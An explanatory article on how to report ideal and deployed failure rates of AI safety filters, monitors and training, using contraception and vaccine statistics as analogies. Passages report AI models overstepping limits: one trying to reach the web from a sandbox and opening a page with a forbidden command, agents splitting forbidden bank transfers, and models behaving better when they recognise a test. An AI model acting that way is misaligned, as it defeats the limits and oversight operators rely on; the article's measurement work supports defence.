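# How to report the failure rates of AI safety interventions in tests and in use

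## What are the ideal and the deployed failure rate of a safety intervention?

A safety intervention is anything developers or operators add to an AI system to make harm less likely. The system is usually a chatbot or assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to generate new text.

Some interventions change the model itself. In safety training, the developer trains the model further on examples of how to handle dangerous requests, so that a chatbot declines when someone asks it how to poison a neighbour. Other interventions work outside the model. An input filter checks each request before it reaches the model and might stop one that asks for a working computer virus. An output filter checks the model's reply before the user sees it and might hold one that contains a stranger's home address. A monitor follows a longer stretch of activity and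 raises an alarm when, for instance, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) begins to delete files that nobody asked it to touch. A product safeguard is part of the service around the model, such as an age check at sign-up or a confirmation button before an assistant sends money.

Safety interventions fail some of the time, and there are two ways to state how often. The *ideal failure rate* is how often an intervention fails when it is active, correctly configured and tested under the conditions it was designed for. The *deployed failure rate* is how often the harmful outcome occurs in real use, including cases where someone switched the intervention off or set it up wrongly, or where users sent something nobody had foreseen.

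Consider a hypothetical filter on a chatbot. Most requests, such as one for a pancake recipe, contain nothing for the filter to stop. An *at-risk request* is one on which the filter could fail. Suppose that 10% of at-risk requests lead to harm without the filter (the model's safety training already handles the other 90%) and that 1% do when the filter is active. The ideal failure rate is then 1%. The deployed rate will be higher if the filter runs on only some at-risk requests, and readers can't tell how much higher if the developer publishes only the ideal rate.

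### Perfect use and typical use

Researchers who study contraception have long published two failure rates for each method, one for perfect use and one for typical use. *Contraceptive Failure in the United States* (Sundaram, Vaughan and colleagues, 2017) defines perfect use as following the exact directions. Typical use is whatever couples actually do, including inconsistent and incorrect use "and even outright nonuse among individuals who report using". A close counterpart to this nonuse in AI is a product whose operator believes that a filter is running when it is not. The Guttmacher Institute, a reproductive health research organisation, likewise explains that typical-use rates cover all users of a method, while perfect-use rates cover only those who use it consistently and correctly.

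The perfect-use rate usually comes from clinical trials and the typical-use rate from population surveys, so the two describe different people. Sanders, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Three-Year Contraceptive Failure Rates During the HER Salt Lake Contraceptive Initiative*, list published values of both beside a rate they measured at clinics in Utah. The table gives pregnancies per 100 users in the first year. The published typical-use figures for the pill and the condom come from the US national survey of 2006–2010 that Sundaram and colleagues analysed. That survey had too few implant users for a separate estimate, so the implant's 0.1 is the value that Sanders and colleagues list. For implants and intrauterine devices together, the survey gave about 1 per 100, with a wide margin of error.

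| Method | Perfect use, published | Typical use, published | Typical use, Utah clinics with free supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 0.3 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Male condom | 2.0 | 13.0 | 1.9 |
| Implant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The pill's national typical-use failure rate is about 23 times its perfect-use rate, and the condom's is about six and a half times its own. The pill fails roughly a seventh as often as the condom under perfect use, but a little over half as often under typical use. A couple who switched from condoms to the pill on the basis of the perfect-use rates would therefore expect a much larger improvement than most couples get. The two listed rates for the implant are the same, presumably because the user has nothing to remember once a clinician has put it in. Safety training resembles the implant in this respect because it is built into the model, while a filter that each business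 customer has to switch on is more like the pill.

The last column shows how far a deployed rate depends on circumstances. The Utah clinics provided counselling, the chosen method on the same day, an initial three-month supply of pills and free refills. Of 1,065 pill users, 20 became pregnant in the first year while still on the pill. That is 1.9 per 100 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.9), compared with 7.0 in the national survey for the same sort of pill. Sanders and colleagues concede that their results may describe a best case, a kind of typical use with support. Their condom figure deserves little weight because it rests on one pregnancy among 52 users.

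A national average also covers very different groups. Sundaram and colleagues found that the pill failed for 13% of users below the poverty line and 5% of those with at least twice that income. For condoms, the figures were 24% and 7%. The average also changes over time. The condom failure rate was 18% in 1995, 17% in 2002 and 13% in 2006–2010, and the researchers found no obvious reason for the fall. A typical-use rate always describes a particular population in a particular period, so reports of deployed failure rates in AI need to state both.

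### Efficacy and effectiveness

Vaccine researchers make a similar distinction between efficacy and effectiveness. *The public health value of vaccines beyond efficacy* (2017) reports that efficacy usually means how an intervention performs under ideal and controlled circumstances, while effectiveness means how it performs in the real world. *Tempering implementation optimism* (2025) describes efficacy as whether an intervention can work and effectiveness as whether it does work in practice.

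Both figures come from the same formula, which *Oral Cholera Vaccine Efficacy and Effectiveness* (2021) gives as

efficacy or effectiveness (in %) = (1 − RR) × 100,

where RR, the relative risk, is the risk among vaccinated people divided by the risk among unvaccinated people. For the hypothetical filter, RR is 1% divided by 10%, or 0.1, and the efficacy is 90%.

A failure rate, such as a contraceptive's, measures how much harm remains. Efficacy measures how much of the harm the intervention removed, so it needs a comparison group without the intervention. A filter that cut harm from 50% of at-risk requests to 5% would also have an efficacy of 90%, but it would leave five times as much harm as the filter in the example. A reader who has only one of the two numbers needs the example's 10% baseline to work out the other.

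The comparison group must also be fair. *The public health value of vaccines beyond efficacy* requires that vaccinated and unvaccinated people face the same risk of exposure. Random assignment is the best way to ensure this. The same requirement applies to AI safety interventions. If careful companies switch a filter on and careless ones leave it off, comparing their harm rates measures the effect of the companies' carefulness as well as the effect of the filter.

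A good trial can predict routine use badly because the choices that help to isolate a vaccine's effect also make the trial less like a public health programme. According to *Oral Cholera Vaccine Efficacy and Effectiveness*, trials deliberately select ideal subjects, give the vaccine in highly structured settings and follow everyone closely.

The COVID-19 vaccines show why a trial efficacy and a real-world effectiveness can't always be compared directly. In November 2020, *What is the difference between efficacy and effectiveness?* (Joi, 2020) cited trial efficacies of 94.5% for Moderna's vaccine and 90% for Pfizer's. *Interim Estimated Effectiveness of 2025-2026 COVID-19 Vaccines in Adults* (2026) put the effectiveness of that season's vaccines in US adults at 50% against emergency and urgent-care visits and 55% against hospitalisation. The difference of some 40 percentage points does not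 measure the gap between trial and practice, because the comparison group and the outcome changed as well. The trials compared vaccinated people with a placebo group. The later study compared adults who had received the newest dose with adults who had not, many of whom already had some immunity, and it counted medical visits and hospital stays. Subtracting a laboratory failure rate for an AI filter from a rate in live traffic can mislead in the same way.

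### What carries over to AI, and what does not

As in medicine, a failure rate belongs to an intervention together with the conditions of its use. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes the medical parallel explicit for red teaming, the practice of attacking an AI system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Red teams often report an *attack success rate*, which is either the share of attacks judged to have produced the harmful behaviour or the share of attack goals for which at least one attack did so. They have to state which one they are reporting.

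Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. Those percentages describe the patients in the trial, and they only estimate how much better the new treatment would be for other patients. An attack success rate likewise estimates how often attacks in a wider population would succeed. Its meaning is clear only once the tester has specified which harmful goals are in scope, what counts as success and what resources the attacker has. The ideal failure rate of a filter requires the same specification.

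In a contraceptive trial, ideal conditions are easy ones, with motivated participants and frequent reminders. But developers often design an AI safeguard to withstand deliberate attack, so the conditions it was designed for can be much harsher than ordinary traffic. The ideal failure rate of an AI safeguard can therefore be higher than its deployed failure rate, which hardly ever happens with the pill.

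Unlike contraceptives, safety interventions also face attackers who adapt. Vaccines are a closer comparison because viruses change. *Interim Estimated Effectiveness of 2025-2026 COVID-19 Vaccines in Adults* reports that in May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration recommended a new vaccine strain to match the virus then in circulation. But people who want a harmful answer from a chatbot, unlike viruses, can study its refusals and try again. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective article with no new measurements, cites red-team work in which attackers did this. A failure rate measured against last year's attacks may therefore not hold for current attackers.

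One woman forgetting a pill doesn't change another woman's risk, but copies of an AI model are identical, so wording that defeats a safeguard in one conversation will probably defeat it in many others once people share it. Two filters with the same 1% failure rate can therefore end up with very different rates in use. Suppose one misses a scattered 1% of at-risk requests, while the other misses only requests on a single narrow topic, which make up 1% of the total. The first will probably stay near 1%, but the second could fail ten times as often within a day of somebody noticing the gap, even if the filter itself doesn't change.

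AI developers also replace models within months and often change the filters at the same time, so a deployed rate that took half a year to measure may describe a product that has already been replaced. By contrast, Sanders and colleagues, writing in 2026, could still use survey data from 2006–2010 as their benchmark for the pill. Seasonal vaccines are a better precedent on this point, because researchers estimate their effectiveness each season. For the 2024–25 vaccines, *Estimated Effectiveness of 2024-2025 COVID-19 Vaccination Against Severe COVID-19* (2026) reported 40% effectiveness against hospitalisation, with a confidence interval from 27% to 51%. The 55% estimate for the following season came from a separate study, so the increase does not prove that the vaccine improved, but nobody had to rely on the old estimate.

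### The quantities behind a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures (the *numerator*) divided by the number of opportunities to fail (the *exposure*). Testers may count exposure in requests, conversations, users or hours. If the hypothetical filter is active on 1,000 at-risk requests and 10 of them lead to harm, the failure rate is 10/1,000, or 1%.

A measured failure rate depends on which periods of exposure are counted and how long they last. Sundaram and colleagues measured exposure in months of contraceptive use. For women who were still using a method at the time of the interview, they ended the count two months earlier, because some of those women might have been pregnant without knowing it. Including those months would have added exposure during which some pregnancies could not yet be counted. Among the pill users in Utah, the cumulative failure rate rose from 1.9 per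 100 after one year to 3.0 after three. Kasneci and Kasneci make a similar point about AI systems, which may look safe in tests of a single exchange and still fail over a long interaction.

*Coverage* is the share of at-risk requests on which the intervention is active. *Prevalence* is the share of all sampled traffic that contains the harmful behaviour. If the 1,000 at-risk requests were among a million requests and the rest were harmless, the same 10 failures would give a prevalence of 0.001%. Both this figure and the 1% are correct, but they differ by a factor of a thousand because their denominators are different.

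Two further rates describe how well a filter sorts harmful cases from harmless ones. The *detection rate*, or true-positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Without the filter, 100 of the 1,000 at-risk requests would have led to harm; the filter catches 90 of those, so its detection rate is 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose, that it flags by mistake. The failure rate does not include these mistakes, so a filter that blocked every message would have a failure rate of zero even though it made the chatbot unusable.

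A *grader*, either a person or another model, decides which outputs count as failures. Chouldechova and colleagues use the word "judge" and warn that judges are often highly imperfect stand-ins for the standard that the tester cares about. A grader has its own detection rate and false-positive rate, and its errors change the numerator of the failure rate. Contraceptive research has the same problem. Women in the national survey reported only 38% of the abortions that took place in 2006–2010, so Sundaram and colleagues used counts from a separate survey of abortion patients, which raised the failure rates for the pill and the condom by between 1 and 3 percentage points. Some women may also blame an unplanned pregnancy on a contraceptive that they were not using, which would make the failure rates too high, but nobody knows how many do.

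The Utah study is a smaller example. Its failure rate for implants, 1.0 per 100, was ten times the published rate it listed for comparison. Sanders and colleagues suggest they may have found pregnancies other studies missed, because they searched birth records and clinic files as well as asking participants. But those records supplied only 6 of the study's 96 failures, so the wider search probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

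*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Medical studies face a similar problem called the Hawthorne effect, in which people who know that researchers are observing them may act differently. Sanders and colleagues list it among the limitations of their study, since participants may have used their contraceptives more carefully than they otherwise would have. Kasneci and Kasneci conclude from experiments on language models that good behaviour under one kind of oversight may not carry over to another. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, the measured ideal failure rate will be too low, even if the test uses the right filter, the right settings and a realistic set of requests.

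## What counts as a failure, and out of how many opportunities?

An AI agent that pays a company's bills can fail in three ways. It can try to make a payment that its rules forbid (a harmful attempt), it can write something harmful, such as advice on getting round the rules (a harmful output), or a forbidden payment can go through (a harmful effect). An intervention can change how often one of these happens without changing the others. For example, if the rules forbid transfers above a limit and the bank rejects them all, the harmful effects fall to zero, but the agent makes as many harmful attempts as before.

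Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, counted all three in a simulated bank. Their agents ran on Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting larger sums to stay under the cap. Every prompt ran in three conditions. In the first, the model had no tools and could only reply in text. In the second, the bank blocked forbidden transfers and logged them as attempts. In the third, the bank let them through and logged them as effects. The prompts were ordinary requests to move money, not attacks, though some were complicated by arithmetic, an emergency or a claim of authority.

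Llama 3.1 never gave rule-breaking advice when it could only reply in text, so a tester who counted only outputs would have reported a failure rate of zero. With tools, it broke the rules on 63% of the plain requests and on 85% of those that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. In one example, a user asked for a transfer of $2,000. The model refused in the chat version, made two transfers of $1,000 in the permissive bank, and tried to send the whole sum in the strict bank, which blocked the transfer.

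On requests that required arithmetic, Yu and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%. They conclude that counting only completed violations understates the risk. The conclusion is plausible, but these two numbers support it only weakly. They come from separate runs, so the completed transfers are not a subset of the attempts. The 41% also can't be a share of the 50 prompts that each category had per condition, because that would be 20.5 runs. The paper gives the number of cases as 100, which fits the strict and permissive banks combined, but no forbidden transfer could go through in the strict bank. If all 41 completed violations came from the 50 permissive runs, the completion rate where completion was possible was 82%, the same as the attempt rate.

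Records of real use give clearer examples of the difference between trying to get round a restriction and succeeding. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes some in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is the report on a model's tests that a developer publishes at release). The examples come from monitoring the model's behavior when Anthropic's own staff used it. An early version once tried to get web access from inside a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the internet. The request failed because the sandbox did not have the weakness the model was trying to use. A nearly final version succeeded in opening a web page with a command that its instructions had ruled out.

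Attempts are the better count for an intervention that changes the model itself, such as safety training, because the next product built on that model may not have the bank's block. A finished product is better judged by effects, since customers lose money only when a transfer goes through. Testers of a chatbot that has no tools can usually see only its output and rarely find out whether anybody acted on it.

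### Eight denominators

The hypothetical filter from the previous section handled a million requests, of which 1,000 were at risk, and missed 10 harmful cases. Suppose this was one week's traffic from 50,000 users in 200,000 conversations. Of the at-risk requests, 600 were deliberate attempts to get something harmful, and the other 400 came from people who meant no harm. The 600 attempts were aimed at 150 goals, where a goal is one particular harmful thing that one user wants. Of the 10 harmful replies that the filter missed, nine were responses to deliberate attempts and met five goals, and the tenth went to someone who had asked in good faith. The 10 replies reached five users in six conversations. Before launch, specialists spent 500 hours attacking the filter and found two ways through.

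| Denominator | Question that the rate answers | Rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | How often does a single deliberate try succeed? | 9 of 600, or 1.5% |
| Goal | How often does someone who keeps trying get what they want? | 5 of 150, or 3.3% |
| Conversation | How many conversations contain at least one failure? | 6 of 200,000, or 0.003% |
| User | How many people receive at least one harmful reply? | 5 of 50,000, or 0.01% |
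| User-week | How likely is a failure for one person in one week of use? | 5 of 50,000, or 0.01% |
| Hour of expert effort | How much skilled work does it take to find a way through? | 2 in 500 hours |
| At-risk request | How often does the intervention fail when it has something to stop? | 10 of 1,000, or 1% |
| All traffic | How common is the harm in everything the product does? | 10 of 1,000,000, or 0.001% |

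The highest percentage in the table is more than 3,000 times the lowest, although both are for the same filter in the same week. A developer who wanted to look good would choose the rate for all traffic, and a critic would choose the rate per goal.

Several of these denominators count units that vary in size. A conversation may be a single question or a day's work by an agent with hundreds of steps, and a longer one has more chances to go wrong. Rates per conversation are therefore comparable only if the products have conversations of similar length. Users vary even more. In the example, nearly all of the harm came from a few people who were looking for it, so 0.01% is far too high for an ordinary user and far too low for a hostile one.

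A rate per user also needs a stated period. Suppose the same 50,000 people use the chatbot for four weeks and five of them receive a harmful reply each week. The rate per user-week is 0.01%. The share of users affected over the four weeks could range from 0.01%, if the same five people were affected each week, to 0.04%, if twenty different people were. An operator can't calculate either figure from the other without knowing which users were affected each week.

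Counting failures per hour of expert effort suits interventions meant to make an attack take too much work. But a beginner's hour is not equivalent to a specialist's, and testers who share notes may find the second way through much faster than the first. The rate also doesn't measure how many people will make the effort.

When the denominator is at-risk requests, it is difficult to decide which requests to count. A request that a model should answer does not belong in the count, because answering it is not a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 "harmful" prompts that Chu and colleagues had written to test 17 jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse). One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten others were about political activities, a category in which Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% and read them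 as a weakness of the models. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of those ten prompts, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly harmless.

A test can also include attacks that never reach the model. A *prompt injection* is a malicious instruction hidden in something an agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email. If an agent gets lost before it opens the page, counting that attack as one it resisted would make the agent look safer than it is. In a browser test of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic therefore divided the number of successful attacks by the number each model had encountered. For Opus 5, it chose test environments in which the model always sees the attack.

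A rate for all traffic has the opposite problem, because most of the cases in its denominator gave no opportunity for failure. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 tried to get round safety classifiers (filters that sort content as allowed or forbidden) or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored completions (single replies or steps by the model). Most monitored completions probably had no restriction in the way. The figure is useful for estimating how many incidents to expect, which could be up to 1,000 in ten million completions, but it does not show how often the model respects a restriction that blocks its task.

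### At least one failure in *K* attempts

The rates per attempt and per goal are connected by a simple formula, if every attempt has the same chance of success. Let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds. The attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all *K* of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *K* times, or (1 − *p*)^*K*. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

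probability of at least one success in *K* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the intervention (*p* = 1%) and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one attempt at a given goal succeeds is 9.6% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100.

Published results can be used to check the formula. The security company Gray Swan tests models with prompt injections that worked well against several models in its public competitions. Its Agent Red Teaming benchmark measures the attack success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the rates for Opus 4.5 were 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100.

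VentureBeat printed the same three numbers as results for coding. That can't be right, because Anthropic's coding table for Opus 4.5 gives 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% for 200 with extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting), and 0.7% and 17.5% without it. A security manager who relied on the article would have thought the model failed much more often in coding than the test found.

The newer card for Opus 5 has comparable figures from three more tests. One is Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had come close to a perfect score. The other two use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by practising on the test scenarios. In the table below, all results for Claude models are without additional safeguards, and the Shade results are with thinking switched on. The predictions come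 from the formula.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Goals met, predicted | Goals met, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Agent Red Teaming | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Agent Red Teaming | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 5, Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Indirect Prompt Injection | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, Shade, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 (33%) |
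| Opus 5, Shade, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 1 of 14 (7%) |

The formula's predictions are too high every time, and the computer-use test shows why. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all, and succeeded on 15 of them (0.54%). All 15 successes were in one scenario, where Shade's success rate was 7.5%. It failed on all 2,600 attempts in the other scenarios, so the 0.54% average doesn't describe any of the 14.

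When goals differ in difficulty, an attacker who keeps trying will, on average, meet fewer of them than if every goal had the same average success rate. Suppose there are 100 goals with an average success rate of 20% per attempt. If every goal has a 20% chance, the attacker will meet almost all of them within 50 attempts at each. If 20 goals succeed every time and 80 never do, the average is still 20%, but the attacker will never meet more than those 20. Real tests lie somewhere between these extremes.

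The results for Opus 4.5 almost exactly match a simple model in which 37% of the goals were impossible and each attempt at the other 63% had a 7.5% chance of success. In that model, the success rate would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, and it would be no higher after a thousand. But these three rates aren't enough to prove that any goal was impossible. If the hardest goals were merely very hard, the success rate would keep rising with more attempts, and distinguishing the two cases would require a longer test.

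The formula can also give too low a rate, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing between attempts. A real attacker may use each refusal to improve the next attempt, so that *p* rises. Testers should therefore make all 100 attempts rather than calculate the rate for 100 from the rate for one, or at least state that they extrapolated.

The number of attempts that matters depends on the attacker. VentureBeat contrasts a phishing campaign, which reaches millions of users once each, with a state that runs thousands of variations against a single target. The rate per attempt is a good guide to the number of victims of the campaign. The rate after thousands of attempts matters for the state's target, if the defender allows that many. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact setting they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.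 A product that closes an account after five blocked requests has a different *K* from one that never closes accounts.

### When two attack success rates measure different things

Because the rate per goal rises with the number of attempts, a tester can raise it without finding a better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this had spoiled a published comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates on the model Llama 2 13B of 0.89 for their own attack method and 0.31 for an established one. Both rates were shares of goals, and the same grader judged the results, but the new method had 392 replies per goal in which to succeed and the older method had one.

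A best-of-392 rate is almost bound to be high. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with only a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies. They liken the mistake to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. The new method may still be better, but its rate of 0.89 against the older method's 0.31 is not evidence that it is. A fairer test would have given the older method 392 tries as well.

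Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 2 models with the same 100 prompts to find out how much the extra tries had contributed. They drew 49 replies per prompt under each of 49 settings of the model. The one-shot rate stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all the settings, but the best-of-49 rate varied a good deal because the settings spread the risk across prompts differently. Some settings gave a few prompts a large chance of success and many prompts almost none. Others gave more prompts a small chance, and 49 tries were often enough for such a prompt to succeed at least once. A reader who saw only the best-of-49 figures would think that some settings made the model much less safe on any given reply, which was mostly untrue.

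They also tested repeated sampling without any attack method. They sent the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues, unaltered, to the smaller Llama 2 7B and drew 50 replies to each. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the prompts. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for a single reply from the same model, and 88% for the best of their 17 jailbreaks, which had about 50 tries per prompt. Most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60%. The two teams used different graders, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, but their closeness suggests that much of the jailbreaks' apparent power came from the number of tries. The number of tries can also make an intervention look weaker, since a model that fails on 83% of prompts in 50 tries may be no worse than one that fails on 31% in a single try.

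Failure rates measured over different numbers of attempts can still be compared when the model with the higher rate faced fewer attempts. Anthropic reports that a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, succeeded 3.1% of the time, while an attacker given fifteen attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time. Giving Sol's attacker more attempts could only widen the difference. The ratio between the models depends on the number of attempts. The attacker was 10 times as successful against Sol as against Opus 5 after fifteen attempts, and about 15 times as successful after one, although the second ratio is uncertain because Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2% is rounded. A claim that one model is "ten times safer" therefore has to include the number of attempts.

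### One safeguard, counted by attempt and by scenario

The denominator can also change how useful an intervention appears. Anthropic protects many of its products with probes that inspect what an agent's tools return, such as the text of a web page, and flag anything that looks like a hidden instruction. In the Shade coding test, Anthropic ran the same 40 scenarios with the probes off and on, again with 200 attempts per scenario. It reported both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success.

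| Model | Attempts, probes off | Attempts, probes on | Scenarios, probes off | Scenarios, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, with thinking | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, without thinking | 17.44% | 4.11% | 38 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Mythos 5, with thinking | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

For Opus 5, the probes removed a little over two thirds of both the successful attempts and the broken scenarios. For Opus 4.8, they removed 76% of the successful attempts but only 32% of the broken scenarios. Without probes, the attacker had succeeded about 37 times in the average broken scenario, so the probes could stop most of those successes and still leave the scenario broken. The 76% is the relevant figure for a company that expects each attack to arrive once, while the 32% is relevant if it expects an attacker who will keep trying and needs only one success.

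For Mythos 5, successful attempts fell slightly, from about 36 to 33 out of 8,000, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The probes probably did not make any scenario easier to attack. With so few successes, whether they fall in the same scenario or in different ones is a matter of chance, so the test is best read as finding no clear benefit from the probes for that model. If Anthropic had published only one of the two counts, readers would have seen either a small improvement or a marked deterioration.

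Both counts come from tests in which the attacker had practised on the scenarios, an assumption Anthropic calls deliberately permissive. They are closer to ideal failure rates than to deployed ones, and measuring a rate per request in real traffic would need a different study. The figures also go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026 and, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card.

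### Failures per unit of time

Users and testers both work over time, so it is natural to divide failures by weeks or years. Contraceptive researchers did this for decades with the *Pearl Index*, the number of pregnancies per 100 woman-years of use:

Pearl Index = pregnancies × 1,200 ÷ total months of use.

The 1,200 is the number of months in 100 years. If the women in a study used a method for a total of 12,000 months and had 20 pregnancies, the index is 2.0. The calculation treats every month equally, so 20 pregnancies give the same index whether 1,000 women take part for a year or 100 women take part for ten.

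However, the risk usually falls over time, because the most fertile and the least careful users tend to become pregnant early and leave the study. The pill users in Utah had cumulative failure rates of 1.9 per 100 after one year and 3.0 after three. If they had all stayed on the pill unless they became pregnant, the Pearl Index would have been about 1.9 in a one-year study and about 1.0 in a three-year study, making the same pill look almost twice as good in the longer study.

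A chatbot can produce the same illusion. Suppose that 100 of its 10,000 accounts belong to people who want harmful replies, that each of them has a 50% chance of getting one in any week, and that the company closes an account as soon as that happens. In the first week there are 50 failures, or 0.5% per user-week. Over the first four weeks the rate is 0.24%, and over fifty weeks it is 0.02%. The rate falls even though the filter has not improved, because the attackers' accounts have been closed while harmless users have added almost half a million user-weeks to the denominator. The rate would not fall this way if new attackers kept opening accounts, and it would rise if somebody published a way through the filter.

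Any report of a rate per user-week therefore needs to state how long users were observed. It is better still to report a separate rate for each week, or the cumulative share of users who have experienced a failure by the end of each period. The Utah rates for the pill are cumulative shares, so another study can compare its own first year with the first year in Utah.

The exposure must also match the failures in the numerator. An ideal failure rate is the number of failures under ideal use divided by the exposure under ideal use. Suppose the hypothetical filter runs on only 600 of the 1,000 at-risk requests and fails on 1% of them, letting through 6 harmful cases. Of the 400 requests it doesn't screen, 10% lead to harm, which adds 40. The deployed failure rate is 46 out of 1,000, or 4.6%, and the ideal failure rate is 6 out of 600, or 1%.

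Dividing the 6 by 1,000 instead gives 0.6%, which is too low. This is an easy mistake to make because operators usually know their total traffic better than they know when the filter was on. The error grows as the filter covers fewer requests. If it ran for only 100 of them, it would let through one harmful case, a failure rate of 1%, but dividing by 1,000 would give 0.1% and make the filter look ten times as good as it is. Contraceptive researchers make the same mistake when they ask only the women who became pregnant whether they had used the method correctly. They need to ask everyone in the study about each month, and the operator of a filter needs to record whether it was running for every at-risk request, including those that ended without harm.

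## How and why do test and deployed rates differ?

Missing coverage raises the deployed failure rate, and unusually hard test requests raise the test rate, so either rate can be the higher one.

Suppose that 5% of at-risk requests are hard and the rest are easy. The hypothetical filter fails on 10.5% of the hard requests and 0.5% of the easy ones, which averages to its ideal rate of 1%. A tester who wants to find weaknesses quickly might build a test set in which half the requests are hard. The same filter would fail on 5.5% of that test set.

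### How coverage changes the rate

In the earlier example with 60% coverage, the filter's deployed failure rate was 4.6%. With 70% coverage, 30 of the 300 unscreened requests lead to harm, and so do 7 of the 700 screened ones. That makes 37 out of 1,000, or 3.7%. In general,

deployed rate = (1 − coverage) × rate without the intervention + coverage × rate when active.

The 3.7% failure rate in use is well above the ideal 1% but below the 5.5% from the hard test set. A developer who compared only the 3.7% and 5.5% would see a lower failure rate in use than in testing, and might never notice that 30% of at-risk requests went unscreened.

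| Coverage | Deployed failure rate | Share of the harm that comes from unscreened requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | none |
| 95% | 1.45% | 34% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 53% |
| 70% | 3.7% | 81% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 91% |

Even at 90% coverage, the deployed rate is nearly twice the ideal rate. At 70% coverage, a perfect filter would reduce the deployed rate only from 3.7% to 3.0%, while raising coverage to 80% would reduce it to 2.8%.

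Subtracting the ideal rate from both sides of the formula gives the size of the gap:

deployed rate − ideal rate = (1 − coverage) × (rate without the intervention − rate when active).

For the filter, the gap is 30% of 9 percentage points, or 2.7 points. A weaker filter that only reduced harm from 10% to 8% would have a gap of 0.6 points at the same coverage. A small gap can therefore mean that an intervention is nearly always on, or that it makes little difference when it is on.

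Operators can confuse coverage with the share of customers who use the filter. If 70% of a developer's business customers switch the filter on, but the other 30% receive half of the at-risk requests, coverage is 50% and the deployed rate is 5.5%. Filters running with the wrong settings need a separate term in the calculation. If the filter works properly on 70% of at-risk requests, runs with a bad setting on another 10% and fails on 6% of those, and is off for the remaining 20%, the deployed rate is 0.7% + 0.6% + 2%, or 3.3%.

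The calculation of 3.7% assumes that screened and unscreened requests are equally risky, which is often doubtful. People who want harmful replies may look for products without a filter, and a company that neglects its filter may neglect other safeguards. If 20% of the unscreened requests led to harm instead of 10%, the deployed rate would be 6.7%. Unscreened requests can also be less risky. A company might leave the filter off only in an internal tool whose users rarely ask for anything dangerous. If 2% of those requests led to harm, the deployed rate would be 1.3%, close to the ideal rate even though 30% of requests go unscreened.

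### One model with and without its instructions

Anthropic's system cards contain real values for the two rates in the formula. In claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, every conversation starts with a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. The claude.ai prompt includes guidance on sensitive subjects. Other companies that build products on the same models through an API (application programming interface) have to write their own instructions.

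In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports testing the model on single harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model gave some help with the harm in 5.33% of cases without a system prompt and in 0.47% with claude.ai's system prompt. If 70% of such requests came through claude.ai and the rest through products with no system prompt, the formula would give a failure rate of 1.9%, about four times the claude.ai rate.

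The 70% is only an illustration, and the real rate could well be lower. Many companies write safety instructions, and Anthropic ran the tests without the live monitoring it adds in its products. It also graded strictly, and many of the replies it counted as failures told the user not to take a drug but included too much practical detail. The system prompt also slightly increased refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, from 0% to 0.34%.

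A system prompt can also hide a weakness in the model from people who use only the developer's own product. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the models had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely fixed this. Companies that used the models through the API did not automatically get those updates.

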